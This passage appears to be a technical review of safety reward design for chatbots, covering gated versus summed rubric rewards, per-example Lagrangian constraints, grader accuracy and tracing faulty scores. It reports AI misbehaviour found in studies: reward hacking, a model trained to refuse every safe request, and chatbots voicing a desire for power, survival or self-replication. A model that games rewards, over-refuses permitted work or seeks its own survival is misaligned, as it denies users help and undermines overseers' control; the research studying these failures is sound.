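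Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, with rewritten groups and failure clauses, reached 36.8 and also raised the rubric score to 35.0. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone does not explain the loss. Asking the judge to score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that one overall rating did better than adding up separate verdicts.

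Even the full method left the model 17 points below its starting score on the physicians' criteria. The untrained model did well on them partly because its answers were cautious. A high score on one group of criteria can also still offset a low score on another. A language model judged both sets of criteria. The cases were medical consultations, so the exact figures may not carry over to refusals, but a safety reward that adds up many small criteria also lets a model make up for failing some by meeting others.

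### Gates and vetoes

With a gate, a high score on other criteria cannot make up for breaking a rule the gate covers. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) uses a gate to test AI agents in a simulated emergency department. The test has 195 tasks and 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of them critical to safety. An agent that fails any critical criterion in a task receives zero reward for it. The two models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often met 10 of 11 criteria but still scored zero. They failed at least one critical criterion in 27.5% and 34.0% of runs, respectively.

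That strictness suits a test better than a training reward. On multi-step tasks, the agents typically met about half of the criteria but nearly always failed a critical one. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it gets no training signal when they all score zero, even if some were much closer to success than others.

A gate also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a clean response on each rule, a gate on ten rules gives zero to 18% of clean responses. Under an arithmetic mean, each mistake would remove at most a tenth of the reward. Wrong passes matter too. Dent replaced the language model judge with a program for 44 criteria and found 63 disagreements, 46 of which arose because the judge credited actions the agent never successfully took. Dent warns against using the reward for training as it stands, partly because agents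 already passed 92.9% of the criteria in a set of tasks that mostly called for restraint.

Some developers therefore limit what a gate covers. *CARE* (2026) multiplies an ordinary rubric score by 0-or-1 verdicts, but only for criteria added to stop reward hacking. The strict criteria of Loye and colleagues penalise one dimension of an agent's behaviour, so high scores on other dimensions can still offset a violation. On a benign task, tool use has a weight of 0.5 out of 4.5. If breaking a strict tool-use rule scores −1, an agent that is otherwise perfect still earns 0.78 out of 1.

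Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, keep the verdicts out of the reward altogether. For each prompt, the model produces a group of responses, and a frozen copy of it writes a few yes-or-no criteria and checks that a reference answer meets them. The algorithm then learns from the group only if two conditions hold:

1. At least one response in the group meets each criterion.
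2. Each of the top quarter of responses, ranked by reward, meets at least 60% of the criteria.

Otherwise it skips the group and tries the prompt again later. On a task of revising scientific paragraphs, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 57.8% of the time without the gate and 61.6% with it. On medical questions, the figure rose from 54.2% to 56.1%. Adding the same verdicts to the reward did worse on both tasks, and on the revision task the model learned to make no revisions at all. These experiments did not involve safety training, but they directly compare a gate with a sum using the same verdicts. A gate on groups lets some bad responses through, since it rejects a group only when the failure is widespread or affects the responses with the highest rewards.

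### What an average over responses can hide

Dai and colleagues limit the average cost, so very safe responses can make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

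They also found this problem in a real model, whose average cost was under the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint brought no improvement, because the constraint was already satisfied. They then replaced each cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so that very safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. In the two-prompt example, this changes the average from −2.5 to 2.5. With a limit of zero and the simplest update, the multiplier can no longer fall, because the new cost is never negative.

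The statistical test of Chittepu and colleagues does not solve this problem, since it certifies the average.

A stricter option, which Hounie and colleagues tested in July 2026, is to give every training example its own constraint and multiplier. They fine-tuned models on fixed examples, without a reward. The probability of a refusal had to be at least a set threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another threshold for every safe prompt. Within these constraints, the model had to stay as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe version of itself.

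An example that keeps violating its constraint accumulates a large multiplier, while an easy one has little influence. A single multiplier would apply the same weight to both. Because some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, the researchers also tried a relaxed version that lets an example exceed its limit with a penalty.

The table compares three methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The tail is the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project classified responses as harmless or not.

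| Method | Tail | Harmless responses | Distance from the helpful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 71% | 1.9 |
| One limit on the average | 0.31 | 53% | 0.38 |
| One limit per example | 0.09 | 96% | 0.19 |

With one limit per example, the model refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With an average limit or the other baselines, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. A different setting of the average limit produced 78% harmless responses, but results varied widely between runs and the model moved much further from the helpful model, to a distance of 5.

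Tightening the average limit may not have the same effect. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tighter average limits and larger fixed penalties did little for the worst cases and mostly improved examples that were already close to acceptable.

The experiment used small models. It constrained the probability of refusing, so it does not cover requests that call for a partial answer. A new user's prompt has no multiplier of its own, so the method relies on what the model learned from hard training examples carrying over to similar prompts, which seems to have happened on the test set. It is still unclear whether the method would work in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses throughout training.

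### Two questions as two constraints

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) combines explicit questions with Lagrangian constraints in reinforcement learning. The trained model is a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers requests containing images. A scorer assigns each response three probabilities: that it gives usable help with a harmful request ($p_h$), that it refuses ($p_r$), and that it usefully addresses the request ($p_f$). The training data specify whether each prompt is harmful or benign, so the scorer does not classify prompts.

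The basic reward is $1-p_h$ on harmful prompts and $0.65\,p_f+0.35\,(1-p_r)$ on benign prompts. Han then adds two constraints, each with its own multiplier. The average of $p_h$ on harmful prompts and the average of $p_r$ on benign prompts must each stay at or below 0.10. Over-refusal therefore has its own limit instead of being a side effect of the harm penalty. Because probabilities can't be negative, very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones as they do in Peng and colleagues' example.

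The obvious version of this method barely worked, for two reasons.

The first was the scorer, an open 4-billion-parameter model that Han used without further training. It ranked responses well but estimated rates badly. On benign prompts it estimated an average refusal probability of 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. A multiplier settles when the estimated average equals the limit, which was 0.10 for refusals. Because the estimates were 0.16 too high, that would have required an impossible true refusal rate of −0.06. The refusal multiplier therefore kept climbing, although the model being trained hardly ever refused benign requests, and this pressure against refusing undermined the limit on harm.

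Han confirmed the explanation by distorting the scores from Jev, a more accurate scorer, without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, pushed both multipliers to their cap of 10. Cubing each probability, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, sent both multipliers to zero, and the model was no safer than without constraints. A grader can therefore do well on every ranking test and still make a constraint useless.

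The other trouble came from GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the reward with the penalty included is $1-(1+\lambda)p_h$, so

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}=\frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i-\bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)}=-\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

where $p_i$ is the value of $p_h$ for response $i$. The multiplier cancels. It rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 in these runs, and harm was no lower than without constraints. The cancellation is complete because the basic reward on harmful prompts measures the same thing as the penalty. If the reward also included a separate helpfulness score, as in Safe RLHF, a larger multiplier would still change which responses scored best.

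Han fixed the first problem by using a few hundred responses that another language model had labelled to correct the scores before they reached the constraint and the penalty. The basic reward kept the raw scores, which distinguish better between similar responses. Han addressed the second problem with a variant of GRPO that standardises the reward and each penalty separately before applying the multipliers. The results are averages over three training runs, tested on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 benign ones.

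| Training | Harmful responses | Benign requests refused | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Constraints, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Constraints, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Harm fell in every run with corrected scores. Refusals rose slightly, but 4.0% of 100 benign requests is only four refusals, and the rate was at most 2% on a larger set of 400. By comparison, instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests lowered harm to 5.0% but made it refuse 25% of the 100 benign requests.

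The model that labelled responses for the correction also judged the results, which could have favoured the corrected version. Labels from a different model gave similar results in a related setup (6.6% harm, against 6.1%), and the results of a human check of 200 responses mostly matched the judge's verdicts. The limits apply only to the scorer's averages on training prompts, and training ended after 80 steps without reaching a stricter harm limit of 5%.

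Han also compared fixed weights with moving multipliers, using Jev as the scorer. Under the 10% limit, the harm multiplier peaked at about 2 and then settled at 1.42, and the trained model gave harmful responses to 7.6% of the adversarial prompts. Holding the multiplier at 2 throughout gave 8.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. Holding it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no constraint. The higher multiplier early in training seems to have mattered, so a developer cannot simply use the final multiplier as a fixed weight in a sum. These were single runs, however, and the benefit of the constraint ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points across three runs. The weight that worked for Jev did worse with the open scorer, leaving harm at 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for corrected constraints in the same setup. A developer who changes scorers would probably have to search for the weight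 again.

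## Tracing and correcting a faulty score

Developers often discover a faulty score from the behaviour of the model trained on it. They then have to find and correct the fault without changing the scores that were right. Rule-based rewards make the fault easier to find, because each score comes with a list of the grader's answers and their weights. But some of those answers will be wrong, and a learned cost model is less opaque than its single-number output makes it seem.

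### From the total reward back to a label

The weights in the earlier malware example included +1 for an apology and −1.5 for judgmental language. With these weights, a good refusal scored 1.10, of which 0.2 came from the helpful-only reward model and 0.9 from the apology. Suppose the grader wrongly gives a similar refusal a probability of 0.8 for judgmental language. Its total falls to −0.10, below the 0.05 of the refusal that really does call the user a criminal. A developer can trace the error step by step:

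1. Split the total into its terms. The judgmental term is −1.2, which accounts for the whole drop.
2. Read the response and answer the same question. If the response isn't judgmental, the grader's prompt for that proposition needs work.
3. If the grader was right, check the weight against the synthetic comparisons used to fit it.
4. If the weight matches those comparisons, the written policy that ranked them is the problem.

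The helpful-only score is harder to trace than the other terms because it comes from an ordinary reward model. If that model gives a dangerous answer a high score because it is detailed, the developer can see that the score is too high but not why. A heavier weight on disallowed content offsets the error without correcting the reward model.

A cost model might give the same refusal a single cost of +0.4 that can't be broken down into separate terms. To trace the score, the developer would have to reword the refusal and see how the cost changes, or look for similar responses in the labeled training data.

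### How often the grader is right

Mu and colleagues measured each grader's accuracy on their hand-labelled responses. Mean accuracy rises from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest, but it varies widely between propositions.

| Proposition (accuracy in %) | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully answers the request | 37.0 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 82.9 |
| Suggests specific solutions | 54.4 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 86.2 |
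| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 88.8 |
| Judges the user | 77.2 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 96.9 |
| Uses threatening language | 2.9 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| Mean of all 21 propositions | 43.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 93.6 |

Some of the high accuracies are less impressive than they look. For threatening language, the two smallest graders' accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if one grader nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always "no". If so, about 97% of the labelled responses contain no threat, and a grader that always answered "no" would be right that often. By the same reasoning, always giving the more common answer for "fully answers the request" would be right roughly 62% of the time, so the large grader's 82.9% reflects more skill than its lower rank suggests. Developers need to count misses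 and false alarms separately, which they can do with the published labels.

Even the large grader will often misjudge at least one proposition about a response. A hard refusal involves 15 propositions. If each answer had a 93.6% chance of being right and errors were independent, only 37% of responses would get 15 correct answers. Most of these errors matter little, since the reward rarely ranked a flawed synthetic response above an ideal one, so a developer who finds a wrong answer has to check that it changed the score enough to explain the fault.

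A grader that is accurate on one set of responses may be less accurate on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

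### The model that refused everything

Faults in a learned score can be hard to find. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every safe request because its reward model had seen too few low-ranked refusals of safe prompts. The annotators' instructions asked for diverse responses but did not specify how many safe prompts should include a low-rated refusal, and the researchers did not notice the problem until reinforcement learning had finished.

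The data repair replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a hand-written list of about 50. The chatbot trained after this repair still refused about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation.

The researchers found that the faulty reward model gave refusals and helpful answers almost the same average score on safe prompts. This comparison needed only the reward model and some sample responses, so they could have run it before training and would probably have caught the fault. The failure therefore supports testing a reward model early as well as using rules.

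The raters who favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number caused a different kind of fault. The data recorded their rankings but not their reasons, so it didn't show which rankings depended on the hotline. To correct this, developers have to rewrite the instructions, then find and redo the affected rankings. With a rule-based reward, developers who wanted to allow local helplines could add a proposition about whether the number suits the user's country, but the grader would need to know where the user was.

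### What a correction takes

Both approaches involve repeated checking. Mu and colleagues had to keep revising the grader's prompts. Human labelling required weekly audits of a sample of ratings, and new instructions when the audits found a gap. Annotators also needed worked examples of "diverse" responses.

| Fault | Correction to a rule-based reward | Correction to a cost model |
|---|---|---|
| It misjudges one kind of response | Rewrite a grader prompt, test it on the labelled responses and refit the weights | Add or redo labels and train the cost model again |
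| The written policy has changed | Edit the rule, add any new propositions and refit the weights | Relabel the affected responses and train the cost model again |
| It is too strict or too lenient overall | Change the weights | Change the cost limit |

The cost limit is a single number, so changing overall strictness is at least as easy with a cost model as with rules. For a narrower change, rules clearly take less time and labelling. Similarly, OpenAI says of moderation that it can update the policies its internal grader applies faster than it could retrain a classifier, and it often launches products with strict policies that it later adjusts. A chatbot trained on the old score still needs more training under either method.

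OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how researchers traced a harmless fault in style, a growing tendency to mention goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Researchers compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

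The company removed that reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 also tended to mention goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt used in Codex, its coding tool. Keeping the reward signals separate helped the researchers find the cause, though they found it by comparing scores rather than reading a rule. By the time they found it, the goblin mentions had spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt and into data used to fine-tune later models.

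Confirming that a correction has worked can also be hard. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that standard reward-model benchmarks cannot always show whether fixing one bias helps. Its proof uses four cases with identical benchmark results but different starting models, and training on the corrected reward gives better results in some cases and worse in others. The argument does not seem to depend on how the reward was built, so a rule-based reward that passes its ranking test would presumably still need a trial training run.

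### Why a readable rule can mislead

Fitted weights are hard to interpret when features occur together. Suppose every refusal in the fitting data contains both an apology and a statement of inability, and every other response contains neither. Weights of 1 for the apology and 1 for the statement then give the same totals as weights of 2 and 0, or 3 and −1. Someone reading the third pair might conclude that the policy discourages saying "I can't help". The penalty on large weights that Mu and colleagues used would favour the equal split, but that preference comes from the fitting method, not the policy. The three pairs would give different scores to a response that apologises and then complies, adding 1, 2 or 3 points for the apology.

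A grader may also fail to follow a clear rule. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 models altered safety policies. One policy counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, while another counted even neutral information about a harmful subject as unsafe. On prompts in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. The models were also about as accurate without the original policy as with it. Their verdicts seem to have come largely from their own safety training.

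When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. This suggests that neutral propositions, such as whether a response contains an apology, are easier to redefine than "contains disallowed content". Mu and colleagues may also have avoided some of the problem by using a grader with no safety training. Alloula and colleagues mostly tested verdicts on users' requests, though they report a similar pattern for responses.

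Graders can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a policy for judging AI agents, and three annotators checked that the meaning was unchanged. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for rerunning an identical prompt. Rerunning the prompt alone changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model, so if 5% of verdicts change after a developer edits a rule, the difference may be noise.

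Weng and colleagues did find that graders respond to real changes in strictness. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. This response is much stronger than the one Alloula and colleagues found, perhaps because people label half the cases in the main sample differently under strict and lenient standards.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier-scale model, changed its verdicts no more often after harmless rewording than on identical reruns. Weng and colleagues classify 31% of its changed verdicts as unreasonable, but variation between runs could explain those changes. Stronger graders may therefore be less sensitive to wording, though results from one model are weak evidence for this.

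Some graders write out their reasoning, but it may not show why they gave a faulty score. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy they were given. A developer who relies on this reasoning might correct a reason that had no effect on the verdict.

### Looking inside a learned score

A developer can test a cost model on each harm category separately, even if its training merged the categories. Sorting labelled test responses by type of harm and counting the errors in each group shows where more labels are needed. Other tests can look for general faults, such as reacting to alarming words. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 reward models on realistically altered text and suggests that some rely more on surface wording than on meaning.

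If each category has its own cost, the multipliers help show which limits are constraining the model. Once training has settled, a multiplier of zero usually means that the limit is not reducing the average reward. A positive multiplier estimates how much the average reward could rise per unit if the limit were loosened slightly. At 0.9, for example, loosening the limit by 0.1 would let the average reward rise by about 0.09. But the multiplier depends on the cost model's estimates, which can be wrong. In Han's experiment, the refusal multiplier kept rising although the model hardly ever refused benign requests.

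Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, traced learned safety scores partway back to the training data. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs, some from the Safe RLHF project. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 16,384 features, they picked those that differed most between preferred and rejected responses, and GPT-4o identified 32 of these as strongly related to safety. They used the activity of those 32 features to give each training pair a safety score.

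Reversing the labels on the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores (about 500 pairs) cut the smaller model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 92.3% to 83.1%. Reversing the same number at random did not lower accuracy. So a few hundred influential labels can spoil a learned score, and a random audit could easily miss them. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for random removal.

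The method can help a developer decide which labels to review, but it doesn't fully explain an individual score. The experiments changed the training data, not the features, so they do not prove that a particular feature caused a particular score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the same kind of tool to detect unreliable preferences and intervene without retraining the reward model. Such repairs could reduce the extra work of correcting a learned score compared with editing a rule.

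### What outsiders can inspect

Readable rules help the public only if developers publish them. Mu and colleagues released their labels, their fitting code and the grader prompts for every proposition, but not the grader itself. The prompts apply an example policy that does not reflect any real one. Outsiders can run the prompts on another model, but it may make different mistakes from the original grader. They can test gpt-oss-safeguard directly, but OpenAI's internal grader remains private.

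Outsiders have been able to examine Safe RLHF more closely. Pandit and colleagues ran its cost model on labelled examples and reported errors, and Shi and colleagues trained their reward models partly on its data. Both studies depended more on what the developers had released than on how readable the score was.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave developers an average transparency score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found training data among the areas they disclosed least. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside testers received early versions of GPT-5 to assess risks such as deception and offensive hacking. Such testing can reveal bad behaviour, but tracing that behaviour to a faulty score also requires access to the training rewards.

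Weng and colleagues propose that anyone using a grader publish a "Judge Card", which reports how the grader responds to harmless rewording and to real policy changes. A laboratory could publish one without revealing its rules. But the results would apply only to the policy tested. Of the four smaller models in the study, for example, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under one policy and the most affected under another.

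## Which harms each method covers and misses

A rule-based reward penalises a harmful response only if the written policy names the harm, the developers' tools identify prompts where it could arise, the right rules apply, and the grader detects the fault. If a parent asks about a medicine and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the first condition fails because the example policy of Mu and colleagues has no category for medical advice. The reward would then depend only on the helpful-only score, which might well be higher for a confident, specific dose.

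A cost model skips the first three steps because it scores every response the same way. It can therefore penalize a harm that no policy mentions, but only if that harm resembles something raters labelled.

### Where a rule-based reward can lose a harm

Many written obligations can't be turned into a question about one response. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked three language models whether an AI assistant could obey or break each one in a single response or tool call. A majority of the models said yes for 68.0% of the obligations in AI developers' specifications, but for only 25.4% in financial conduct regulations. Regulations mostly bind firms, as when the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A developer would have to rewrite that duty as a rule about what the chatbot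 says before a grader could check it.

The second step depends on a moderation model, which Mu and colleagues used to find and label safety-related prompts. They note that developers may need to get labels another way for harms that no such model detects. The rules seem to apply only to safety-related prompts found this way, so a harm that the moderation model rarely flags will rarely affect the reward. Reinforcement learning on helpfulness may still provide some protection. On its own, it made their medium-sized model somewhat safer, perhaps because it encouraged politeness.

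The third step, choosing the response type, went wrong for roughly one prompt in eight, assuming the human labels are correct. The table takes the rates at which people agreed with the automatic labels and applies them to the training prompts.

| Automatic label | Training prompts | People agreed | Disputed labels (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2,855 | 85% | 430 |
| Hard refusal | 2,537 | 90% | 250 |
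| Soft refusal | 479 | 96% | 20 |

The human totals for each type imply that people wanted a hard refusal for most of the 430 disputed "answer" prompts, and an answer for most of the 250 disputed hard refusals. A prompt wrongly labelled "answer" still has some protection, because disallowed content counts against a response of any type, but no similar check discourages the model from refusing a harmless prompt wrongly labelled for hard refusal. Labelling errors therefore probably cause over-refusal more reliably than they cause harm.

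Most of the 21 propositions the grader checks concern the response's manner or how fully it answers. Only "contains disallowed content" covers harmful information, and it is defined simply as the response containing unsafe content. The grader's prompt also describes the policy, but the grader's judgement is still learned, much like a cost model's.

The large grader's 96.9% accuracy on this question is less impressive than it sounds, because few of the 518 hand-labelled responses seem to have contained disallowed content. The two smallest graders seem to have given nearly the same answer every time, and their accuracies imply that only about 38 responses did. The large grader made about 16 mistakes, so it could have missed anywhere from none of the harmful responses to about two in five, depending on how many of the mistakes were false alarms. Thirty-eight examples are also too few to measure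 how well it detects harm in each of the four areas.

Success at all four steps still does not guarantee better behaviour, as the five rules that Sparrow's training failed to improve show.

### Harms that nobody listed

The cost model in Safe RLHF is not given the names of harm categories, which might help it to generalise, but the categories still shape its labels. Raters may label a response harmless if its harm is not on their list, and the cost model then learns to score such responses as harmless. These lists change quickly. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* cites one with 14 categories from 2023 and another with 19 from 2024.

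The obvious test is to remove a harm category from the training data and check whether the model still detects it. No one seems to have published this test for a Safe RLHF-style cost model. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) comes closest. It compares a small unsafe-prompt classifier trained on all the data with a version trained without four randomly chosen topics. The table gives F1 scores.

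| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier's scores held up on three of the four topics, and Islam and Surdeanu conclude that it learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. But the reduced training data still included a separate category for harm caused by misinformation, so "false or misleading information" was hardly new to the classifier. No category on the list closely resembles copyright. If all the test prompts on a topic are unsafe, as the labelling suggests, an F1 of 62.2 means that the classifier caught about 45% of copyright violations, down from 77%. Islam and Surdeanu call the lower score reasonable for an unseen topic, but a safety score that misses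 more than half of the violations gives weak protection against them. The result is consistent with learned scores extending to harms that resemble the training categories and failing on those that don't, though four topics are too few to establish a pattern.

A larger version of the classifier also did worse on a different dataset, scoring 87.7 on new prompts from the collection it had trained on but 61.7 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. A plain classifier of the same size trained on ToxicChat scored only 74.5, so perhaps half of the drop comes from the change of data rather than from ToxicChat's difficulty. That change combines unfamiliar harms with different prompt styles and different ideas of what counts as unsafe.

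Gaps in the harmless training examples also matter. On XSTest, the same design wrongly flagged 22.0% of harmless prompts when trained on one dataset and 1.6% when trained on another.

There is less evidence on new attacks. The Safe RLHF cost model became less accurate when its developers introduced adversarial prompts, even though they had retrained it on similar ones. An attack unlike anything in the training data could presumably reduce its accuracy even more.

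A grader in a rule-based reward may also catch some unlisted harms by accident. Alloula and colleagues found that graders rely on their own safety training. This is a fault when a developer wants to permit something, but it could help if the policy omits something dangerous. Mu and colleagues chose a grader without safety training, so theirs would probably offer less of this protection.

### Specific rules and general principles

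A developer can also try to cover unlisted harms with a broader principle. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues compared specific and broad principles on harms that ordinary harmlessness training had left largely unaddressed. The harms were chatbot statements that expressed a desire for power, survival or self-replication, expressed a liking for risk, or insisted that the chatbot had its own identity.

They first wrote four principles for each of these five traits and trained a preference model on the resulting comparisons. The model learned to give lower scores to responses showing the five traits and, to a lesser extent, other traits that the principles did not mention, including narcissism and psychopathy. It was worse at recognising conventional harm than a model trained on human feedback. They then replaced the principles with nine about the good of humanity, such as choosing the response that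 is "less existentially risky for the human race". The model trained with these did nearly as well on most of the traits, and at the largest size it also recognised conventional harm better than the human-feedback model.

The comparison also supports general principles. A chatbot trained with the older harmlessness principles still did not adequately avoid the five traits, because its training did not cover harms missing from that specific list. The chatbots trained on the good of humanity consistently denied any interest in power or survival.

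But the general principle was uneven. On statements about an AI's own identity, the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The principle was effective against the traits only at 175 billion parameters and not at 52 billion. Without helpfulness data, the chatbot also became evasive after about 250 training steps. (These are 2023 models, and a much smaller model might manage today.)

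Scale does not solve the main problem, which is that the principle leaves moral questions to the model supplying the labels. Kundu and colleagues expect that model's idea of "good for humanity" to vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that developers may struggle to detect the resulting bias before deployment. People can at least notice that a specific list omits medical advice.

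Later evidence suggests the room for interpretation is large. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned 56 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution into rules and had five language models judge whether responses in ordinary conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts differed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed in more than 85%.

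Part of this disagreement arises because the researchers turned the principles into absolute requirements, while Anthropic had written them for choosing the better of two responses. The humanity rule makes little sense as a requirement for a reply about, say, a spreadsheet, and the models had to classify replies that don't mention humanity's benefit as violations or not. A rule-based reward requires absolute questions of this kind, so a developer can't simply convert a constitution into propositions line by line.

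He and colleagues reduced the disagreement without rewriting the rules by telling the models how to interpret them. On the five most disputed rules, they tested twelve strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Disagreement was usually highest when the models had no such instruction. Most strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the humanity rule.

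### Cases that a specification does not settle

Even a long specification leaves some cases open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve costs. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind. "Fail" covers both violations and unclear cases.

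| Outcome | Random requests | Requests on which twelve models from four companies disagreed strongly | Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five responses pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five responses fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat requests on which every response fails as a sign of a problem in the specification, since five different answers should include an acceptable one. Some of their cases fit this explanation. One principle requires the model to assume the user's best intentions, while others restrict risky information, so either answering or refusing can violate a principle. Other cases look more like five models making the same mistake. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification calls for presenting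 views from across the spectrum of opinion. The 5.1% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of direct contradictions among these requests, which are much harder than everyday ones.

A specification can also be too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun and passed. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others offered no further help. A reward based only on compliance would score these replies equally. The safe-completion reward, which multiplies safety by helpfulness, would score the more helpful replies higher.

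The three models that checked compliance often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and overall agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One response outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed it because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The Model Spec supports both readings, so in training the reward would depend on which model graded the response.

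The choice of judge affects absolute scores more than rankings. Rhodes and Singer scored the same stored responses with three judges and found that one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the order of the models stayed the same. If such a shift affects all responses alike, it may not matter when scores are summed, but it may still matter under a Lagrangian constraint, as Han's experiment showed.

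More detailed rules can reduce ambiguity in some settings. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examined 37,286 moderation decisions on Reddit's AskReddit forum, whose moderators have refined their rules for over a decade. Giving the auditing model the full text instead of only the headline rules cut the share of ambiguous decisions by 10.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came from adding a short description to each rule.

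However, graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked a panel of language models which rules an automated checker could verify. More detailed instructions, with worked examples, reduced disputed cases by 30.9 points for the EU AI Act and 19.6 points for US financial rules, but made no overall difference for rules written for AI agents. Where disputes fell, the models' answers moved further from the correct answer. A developer who clarifies a grader's prompt until several graders agree should still compare their verdicts with human labels.

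### Longer lists and more lenient judges

Adding a rule to cover a missing harm can change how a judge applies the existing rules, as Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model judged the conversations against each rule in a separate request, then against the whole list at once.

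In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

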